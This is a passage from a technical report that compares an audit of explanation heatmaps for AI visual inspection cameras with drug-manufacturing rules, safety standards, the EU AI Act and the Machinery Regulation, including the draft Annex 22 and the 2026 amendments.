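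### The EU's draft rules for drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers already have to test automated inspection machines with known samples. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, a guidance page for the industry, cites clause 8.32 of Annex 1 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, which calls for these challenge tests before start-up and at regular intervals. A proposed Annex 22 would add rules for AI, including one on explanations. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft in cooperation with PIC/S, an international scheme for medicines inspectorates.

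PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies only to models that don't learn during use and that give identical outputs for identical inputs. An image classifier with frozen weights qualifies. The draft rules out generative AI for critical uses.

Section 8 covers explainability. Under clause 8.1, systems should record during testing the features in the test data "that have contributed to a particular classification or decision". Where applicable, manufacturers should use feature attribution, such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools such as heatmaps to highlight the key factors. Under clause 8.2, approving the test results includes reviewing these features to ensure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features".

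Neither clause specifies a test for the heatmap. A manufacturer could record DenseNet121's Grad-CAM heatmaps, which did no better than random order on the wafer maps, and appear to comply. A stricter reading seems more natural, since a heatmap that performs at chance doesn't record the features that contributed to a decision. An inspector could reasonably ask how the manufacturer knows that its heatmaps record those features, and a deletion score with its random control would answer that directly.

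The review in clause 8.2 depends even more on faithfulness. If an unfaithful heatmap highlights the scratch, reviewers will approve the classifier that relies on the clamp. The draft's glossary defines a feature as a pattern in data, but a heatmap shows only a location, so the manufacturer also needs something like the audit's feature review.

Section 8 of the draft applies to testing, so it doesn't require a factory to show heatmaps to inspectors on the line. It gives SHAP and LIME as examples, which is slightly awkward because their results can differ between runs, while the draft requires identical outputs. That requirement applies to the model, but saving the explainer's random seed would avoid a dispute over whether it also covers the explanations.

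### How the other sections match the audit

The rest of the draft concerns the model's performance, but most of it can serve for the heatmap as well.

| Section of the draft | What the manufacturer should do | Matching part of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, Intended use | Describe the task, the expected variation in the inputs and any subgroups, such as sites, equipment and defect types | The claim, and results by defect type and station |
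| 4, Acceptance criteria | Define measures and pass marks before testing | The pass criteria |
| 5, Test data | Use a representative sample that is large enough in every subgroup, and justify exclusions | The choice of images, and keeping blank heatmaps in the sample |
| 6, Test data independency | Keep test data and physical test objects out of training, and record each use | Assigning whole lots to one set, and logging every run |
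| 7, Test execution | Approve a test plan in advance and investigate any departure from it | The dated audit plan |
| 10, Operation | Evaluate every change, and monitor performance and input data | The triggers for repeating the audit, and the monthly check |

Clause 4.3, one of several that would affect how an auditor works, requires the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The factory therefore needs miss rates for its human inspectors, which an attribute study can provide. The heatmap doesn't replace an earlier process, so the auditor has to compare it with the random control and RISE instead.

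Clause 5.6 discourages the use of generated test data, such as images from generative AI, and requires full justification for any use. A deletion score is calculated entirely from altered images, and one method of filling the deleted areas uses an image generator. The clause seems aimed at accuracy tests, where artificial images could inflate the result, but the audit plan should still state that the altered images are used only to test the heatmap and don't count towards the miss rate.

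Section 6 restricts who may see the test images. It forbids copies outside a controlled store and bars anyone who has had access to the images from training the same model, unless they work alongside a colleague who hasn't. An engineer who diagnoses a bad heatmap on the test images and then retrains the network would normally break this rule. Using spare images for the diagnosis avoids this.

Clause 2.2 should help factories that buy their systems, because it requires the manufacturer to have and review the documentation even when a supplier trained and tested the model. A buyer could cite the clause when negotiating for the list of training lots or the explainer's settings.

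If an operator makes the final decision and the manufacturer has therefore tested the model less thoroughly, clause 3.3 of the draft requires the manufacturer to monitor the operator's performance like that of any manual process. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes this as a trade in which monitoring the operator is the harder half, because most teams have more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently. If the operator sees a heatmap, a trial with correct and deliberately wrong heatmaps would provide some of the evidence that the operator reviews consistently.

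Bhandari also describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of manufacturing incidents from written reports. Each rating looked reasonable to the person who approved it. A review of several months of ratings then showed that one packaging site had never received a rating above "medium", although some of its incidents should have been rated high risk. The model was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as "sterile". Reviewers who approve heatmaps one at a time could miss a similar pattern, so a review under clause 8.2 should count the highlighted features by station and defect type.

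### The draft's status in December 2026

Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. In February, EMA (2026) reported that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments and that the final document should appear by the end of the year. By June, the planned date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). Bhandari's article of 4 November still described the text as a consultation draft.

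Much of the debate is about generative AI. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, lists questions on adaptive models, safeguards and human oversight, but none on whether an explanation is faithful. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) commented on most of the draft's sections but proposed no change to section 8. Its general comments could still affect that section, because the society wants the annex to state what regulators expect and not how to achieve it, and the reference to SHAP, LIME and heatmaps concerns how. If EMA accepted this argument, the final text might keep the review of features but drop the list of techniques, leaving manufacturers with more responsibility for showing that their chosen method works.

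In the meantime, AI in drug factories comes under Annex 11, on computerised systems. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the annex was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind. A new PIC/S guide to qualification and validation took effect on 1 October 2026, but GMP Insiders' *PIC/S Issues PI 006-4 on Qualification and Validation, Effective 1 October 2026* describes it as guidance and training material for inspectors, without legal force. A manufacturer planning a system now could sensibly use the draft's sections 3 to 7 as a template, since a careful validation would include nearly everything in them anyway.

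### Non-destructive testing and general quality standards

Inspectors use non-destructive testing to look for flaws inside welds, castings and pipes, often with X-rays or ultrasound, and the field has its own guidance on machine learning. The standards body ASTM publishes guide E3327 on qualifying and controlling assisted defect recognition, in which software marks possible flaws on digital X-ray images. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), which works mainly on nuclear plants, publishes recommended practice RP 13 on qualifying inspection systems that use machine learning.

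ENIQ's general approach to qualification combines trials on test pieces with a technical justification, a written case that the inspection can find its target flaws. The trials resemble an attribute study. Faithfulness results would fit better in the technical justification, as evidence that the network responds to the flaw and not to, say, the lettering on the X-ray image. A black fill would be a poor choice here, because on a conventional X-ray image a dark patch means less metal.

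ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, is much less specific. Its 2015 edition requires an organisation to keep evidence that its monitoring and measuring resources are fit for their purpose. For a camera station, that evidence is the attribute study. The standard doesn't mention heatmaps, but if an inspector uses one to decide whether a part conforms, there is a strong case that the heatmap is part of the measuring system. The audit record then belongs in the same controlled file as the attribute study, with the same version number and approval. IATF 16949 adds a requirement for measurement systems analysis, but neither standard specifies a faithfulness test.

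### The argument that performance testing is enough

Many engineers would spend the whole budget on measuring the accept-or-reject rate. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* makes this case for drug vials and syringes. It argues that a manufacturer can assure reliable performance by freezing the model and putting it through the existing validation, without changing the qualification strategy.

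Industry practice often follows this view. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), an interviewer asked Jorge Delgado of the drug company Amgen how he handles regulators' concerns about explainability. Delgado answered by listing the seven steps of a draft framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, which run from defining the question and the context of use to judging whether the model is adequate. None of the steps he lists requires explaining individual decisions.

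Performance figures can also be very persuasive. *DVQI* (2023), a paper on electronics inspection, reports a false-reject rate of 0.11% over 5.7 million components, against 1.72% in the developers' internal tests. For that many components, the difference is between roughly 6,300 and 98,000 false rejects. No deletion score is linked so directly to cost. But the false-reject rate needs to be reported with a miss rate, because a system that accepted every component would have no false rejects.

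The audit evidence partly supports the argument. DenseNet121 was the best of the wafer-map classifiers even though its heatmaps failed, and in the resizing experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues, counting missed defects was enough to reveal the damage. The three-station study would also reveal the clamp problem.

The argument is weaker when the reference is poor. ISPE's *Vision Inspection Using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes a network for inspecting freeze-dried vials. Its developers measured how closely it could replicate the existing inspection software. Delgado cites some estimates that conventional systems reject up to 20% of acceptable products, and a network that agreed perfectly with such a system would repeat its mistakes.

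Rare defects are a more basic difficulty. If a system finds all $n$ defective parts in a test, the highest miss rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system misses none of 30 cracked vials, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cracked vials with no misses, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A factory that sees five cracks a year will never collect that many, and cracks made on purpose may look different from real ones.

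### When the audit adds something

An explanation audit is worth doing when someone acts on the heatmap. If an inspector searches only the bright area, or an engineer approves a classifier because its heatmaps look right, the heatmap affects quality, but no accept-or-reject study has tested it.

The audit also helps when the factory can't separate a defect from its circumstances. The three-station study works because a bracket fits into any station. But if a crack occurs only in one supplier's castings, and they all have the same surface finish, the factory can't test the crack on a different finish. Even perfect accuracy on those castings can't show whether the network has learned the crack or the finish. An engineer can find out by using a faithful heatmap and then covering the crack to test the network again. The audit is also useful when a defect has only 30 examples. It can't lower the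 10% limit, but it may reveal that the network relies on something likely to change next month.

The audit is also useful when a manufacturer investigates a complaint. ISO 9001 requires an organisation to look for the causes of a nonconformity when it evaluates the need for corrective action, and a miss rate doesn't identify them. If a cracked vial reaches a hospital, the engineer needs to know whether the network responded weakly to the crack or not at all. The heatmap can help with this only if an audit has already shown that it can be trusted.

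Where none of this applies, the factory should switch the heatmap off and spend the money on more defective samples for the attribute study.

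## Using the audit as evidence under safety standards and AI law

The bracket line sorts products, so if its camera misses a scratch, a customer gets a scratched bracket. A similar camera above a conveyor could stop the belt when somebody climbs onto it, and if it misses them, they may lose an arm. Both systems could use the same network design and explainer, but functional safety standards and most of the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply only to the second.

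Some cameras, such as one that checks brake discs for cracks, fall between these two cases. Such a camera also sorts products, but a missed crack could injure a driver months later. Its status under AI law is less clear than in the other two cases.

### Where the audit fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the conveyor camera, the main claim would be that the automatic stop makes the belt acceptably safe in this hall, and the smaller claims might be:

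| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The classifier misses fewer than 1 in 100 people on the belt | Staged tests |
| The belt stops before the person reaches the rollers | Measured stopping times |
| The classifier responds to people, not to something that accompanied them in the tests | Heatmap audit, feature review and tests without the suspected feature |
| The factory will notice if conditions change | Monthly check and incident reports |

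The audit supports the third claim. For example, if everyone in the staged tests wore a high-visibility vest, a faithful heatmap could show that the network had learned to detect the vest and might miss a visitor in a dark coat. The engineer would then know to repeat the tests without the vests.

The audit can't supply the miss rate in the first claim. IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 demands. As with the cracked vials, supporting that figure takes about 300 tests without a miss, and level 3 takes about 3,000. The classifier needs a lower miss rate still, because the camera, wiring and brake can fail too.

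A deletion score can't replace these tests. On the wafer maps, ViT-Tiny had the best one but about twice DenseNet121's error rate.

One confirmed shortcut is enough to refute the third claim, but passing the audit means only that the reviewers found no shortcut in their sample. The safety case should therefore state how many images the reviewers checked and what conditions those images covered.

### Functional safety standards

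ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the general guide to AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its section on explainability warns that a system may give clear and coherent information about its decisions that is inaccurate or incomplete. A plausible but unfaithful heatmap has this problem. The report recommends considering whether explanations are correct, complete and reproducible, and mentions RISE as an option when nobody has access to the model's internal states. It doesn't describe how to test a heatmap for correctness or set a passing score.

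A later section describes heatmaps of a network's internal nodes as useful for understanding decisions, but says that an explanation taken from the middle layers of a deep network isn't enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate it. Grad-CAM also uses a single layer, though usually a late one, so this caution at least partly applies to it. A deletion test partly addresses the problem because each step runs the whole network, from pixels to output.

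TR 5469 also favors designing a system to tolerate failures over relying only on a better model. On the conveyor, a light curtain that stops the belt independently of the camera would probably improve safety more than a better heatmap, and the safety case would depend less on why the network produces its outputs.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, will turn guidance into requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists February 2025 as the start date for the project on Part 1, which contains the requirements. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which covers examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The published scope of Part 1 covers properties, risk factors and methods but doesn't mention explanations. A manufacturer who needs a reference now should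 cite TR 5469 and check the final text of TS 22440 once it is published.

#### Standards for road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), covers AI systems installed in production vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a factory camera that inspects car parts. It is still a useful model because it devotes a clause to assurance arguments, gives an example of one in an annex, and requires manufacturers to re-evaluate the argument periodically during operation. Its table of contents lists no clause on testing explanations, but one clause covers confidence in software tools that support the safety life cycle, and an engineer could reasonably treat the explainer as such a tool. ISO has marked the specification for revision since February 2026.

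ISO 21448, which covers hazards that can arise without a fault in the vehicle, is more directly relevant to the audit. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), the standard recommends analysing whether a model's decisions are based on relevant data rather than artefacts, and manufacturers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion. The analysis is only as reliable as the explanations it uses, so the faithfulness test should come first.

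Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about heatmaps as safety evidence. In *Output Type Before Quality*, they derived 19 criteria from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and two other publications, then asked whether each type of explanation could meet each criterion in principle, regardless of how well it was implemented. Grad-CAM met two, partly met three and failed 14. A structural causal model, which is a diagram of causes and effects with estimated strengths, met 16 and partly met the other three. Hazard analysis, for example, needs a chain such as "glare hides the person, the classifier misses them, the belt keeps moving", which a heatmap can't express. They consider Grad-CAM admissible only for verifying a model, not for identifying hazards or investigating incidents.

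The scores need outside confirmation because all four researchers work for NVIDIA and did the scoring themselves. They also acknowledge that a less strict reading of "causal" would favour causal models less. Their pilot shows that an output can be the right type but have poor content. They disturbed 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, such as adding fog or changing the brightness. At the main setting, the fitted causal model connected only three of the seven disturbances to changes in the planned route, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips detected an effect for all seven.

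Priyadershi and colleagues call that comparison correlational, but it is an experiment because they applied the disturbances themselves. A deletion test is the same kind of experiment. It gives the safety engineer a measured effect that the heatmap alone doesn't contain, but this is the effect of editing pixels, not of glare or a dirty lens in the real hall.

### Standards on explainability and AI management

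ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes explainability methods and their properties for developers, users, regulators and others. A summary of the ISO/IEC (2025) text lists evaluation of the explainability component and the role of explainability in verification and validation among its subjects. An auditor can use the standard for shared vocabulary and to justify including an explanation test in the validation plan. The pass marks still have to come from the audit plan.

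DIN SPEC 92001-3, published in 2023, is a German guide to explainability over an AI system's life cycle. It suits the first step of an audit because it helps identify who is affected by a model's opacity and what kind of explanation would help them. A DIN SPEC carries less weight in a contract dispute than a national standard because a small group can produce one without the full consensus process.

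ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including risk assessment, documentation and responsibilities. It lists transparency and explainability among the objectives an organisation may choose. Certification applies to the management system, so a supplier's certificate isn't evidence about a particular heatmap.

| Document | Does it ask for explanations? | Does it ask for tests of them? |
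|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Recommends considering them | Recommends considering their correctness, without a method |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (in development) | Not in the published scope | Not in the published scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Treats explainability as a safety-related property, in an informative annex | No dedicated clause |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Describes methods for producing them | Describes evaluation |
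| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only as an optional objective | No |
| DIN SPEC 92001-3 | Gives guidance on choosing them | Sets no pass mark for heatmaps |

### When an inspection system is high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) changed both the definition of these systems and the timetable in July 2026, so guides based on the 2024 text are out of date.

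A system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU product laws, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must need a conformity assessment by an independent body. The amendments clarify that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component, so a camera that rejects brackets with cosmetic scratches is not high-risk. The conveyor camera is a safety component because its purpose is to protect people, but it is high-risk only if the product also needs an independent assessment.

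The brake-disc camera is harder to classify. Under the same article, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a missed crack could do that. However, the camera is part of an inspection machine in the factory, not a component of the car, and a missed crack doesn't endanger the machine's operators. The second argument seems stronger, because the high-risk test still refers to a component of a particular product. But the new wording is broad, and a manufacturer of safety-critical parts should get legal advice before relying on this argument.

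A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. If a supplier designed the inspection system to rank inspectors by how often they overrule it, the ranking could count as a listed use even though defect detection doesn't.

| System | Original date for high-risk duties | Date after the 2026 amendments |
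|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as evaluating workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier who retrains a network after that date will have to decide whether the change is significant, and an audit record for each version would help document that decision.

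Since February 2025, companies that provide or use AI, even in ordinary inspection cameras, have had to address the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. The amendments soften this duty, requiring companies to take measures that support AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level. Telling inspectors what the heatmap failed to do in the audit would be a sensible measure.

### What Articles 11, 13 and 14 require

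The Digital Omnibus on AI left Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act unchanged and altered Article 11 mainly to let smaller companies use a simplified form. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows the changes.

Article 11 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. The documentation must include dated and signed test reports and an assessment of the measures that help users interpret the output. If a heatmap is one of those measures, the audit record belongs in the documentation.

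Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe known limits and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. The words "where applicable" mean that a provider can comply without a heatmap, but a provider who includes one must describe it correctly. An instruction such as "the colours show why the system rejected the part" would be wrong for a heatmap like DenseNet121's, which did no better than chance. This requirement for correct instructions is probably the strongest legal argument for a faithfulness test, although the article doesn't mention one.

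Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people who supervise it can interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it. A trial with deliberately wrong heatmaps produces direct evidence about over-reliance. Given the chocolate-bar results, a supplier can't assume that adding a highlight improves oversight.

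The amended Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A machine builder that buys a classifier from a supplier could use this requirement to ask for the weights or a supervised audit session. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt.

### How the rules for machinery changed

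These three articles no longer apply directly to safety components in machinery, such as the conveyor camera. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to another part of the Act's annex, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products listed there. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports that this change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

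The requirements will instead come through the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including those in Articles 11, 13 and 14, and are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Machine builders should still plan for the content of the three articles, but wait for the Commission's text before choosing a document format.

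The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the control system of machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. Where relevant, such machinery must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. A stored heatmap could form part of the record of decisions, but an unfaithful one would mislead an investigator. Storing the image and the exact model version is safer, because an engineer can then recompute the heatmap with a better explainer.

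The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" also affects whether a system is high-risk. The regulation requires independent assessment of safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. A classifier with frozen weights was trained on data but doesn't change in use, so a manufacturer could argue that the phrase doesn't cover it. An authority could reply that the phrase refers to how the behaviour arose.

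Harmonised standards, which give manufacturers a recognised way to show compliance, would settle some of these questions. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes in its briefing *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that none yet addresses AI under that regulation. Until such standards exist, machine builders may rely on standards recognised under the AI Act.

### What certification experts and a UK regulator think

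Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification between January and March 2024. They recruited the experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland through their own networks, so the views may not be typical elsewhere. Some experts expected explanations to play a minor role in certification, because performance thresholds already exist or because explanation methods are too unreliable. Others, especially those who had used explanations to find model errors, wanted to use them as one piece of evidence among several.

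Almost all of them thought that explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies. User studies are needed to measure whether people understand the system, which is part of explainability, but an audit can test faithfulness without them.

According to two experts, a more practical problem is that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard's requirements but assume that the evidence itself is correct. Explanations can be incorrect even when the manufacturer is honest. A certifier who checked only that the file contained heatmaps would accept DenseNet121's, even though they fail against a random control.

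Another expert pointed out that safety engineers normally test a few cases and assume that the results hold for all similar ones. Neural networks undermine this assumption because nobody can say in advance which images a network will treat as similar. Likewise, an audit that finds 200 heatmaps faithful doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

Who does the testing also matters. In the interviews behind *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2023), suggestions included having certifiers apply explainers themselves and having regulators require developers to do so. Some interviewees favoured hidden test sets that only the certifier holds. To combine these ideas, the developer could run the full audit and the certifier could then rescore the heatmaps on 200 hidden images. Including a random control, the rescoring would take about 13 minutes at ten queries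 a second.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explored similar questions in a virtual workshop on 18 March 2025. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, describes the outcome as findings, not formal policy. The case study was OncoFlow, a tool that uses language models to suggest cancer treatments, so the discussion concerned written reasoning and importance charts more than image heatmaps.

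Participants wanted different explanations for developers, regulators, clinicians and patients, and suggested a standard template for written explainability statements. They noted that methods such as SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining. They proposed judging reliability by comparing several methods and checking whether the results match what clinicians find plausible. Neither check would reveal the bracket classifier's reliance on the clamp if both explainers highlighted the scratch, so a manufacturer who followed these suggestions would still need a faithfulness test.

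### Audit items against requirements

The AI Act requirements listed below are binding only for high-risk systems, and for machinery they depend on text the Commission has yet to issue. The standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Audit item | Closest requirement or guidance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended use | AI Act, Article 11 | None for the system; the heatmap's own purpose may be missing |
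| System version and test report | AI Act, Article 11 | No explicit field for the explainer's layer or settings |
| Deletion and insertion scores | TR 5469 on correct explanations; TS 6254 on evaluation | No required score or pass mark |
| Random control | None | A heatmap that performs at chance can enter the file unnoticed |
| Second fill | None | A supplier can report only the more flattering fill |
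| Model-agnostic baseline | TR 5469 mentions RISE | It suggests RISE for insight, not as a comparison |
| Stability | TR 5469 on reproducible results | A heatmap that never changes would pass |
| Feature review | ISO 21448; draft Annex 22 for drug factories | No required test of the heatmaps that reviewers rely on |
| Trial with inspectors | AI Act, Article 14 | No requirement to test the effect of wrong heatmaps |
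| Known failures and on-screen notice | AI Act, Article 13 | No duty for ordinary sorting systems |
| Monthly check | AI Act rules on monitoring after sale; ISO/PAS 8800 on operation | No explicit check for changes in the heatmap |
| Miss rate with a confidence interval | TR 5469 on target failure rates | The heatmap audit can't supply it |
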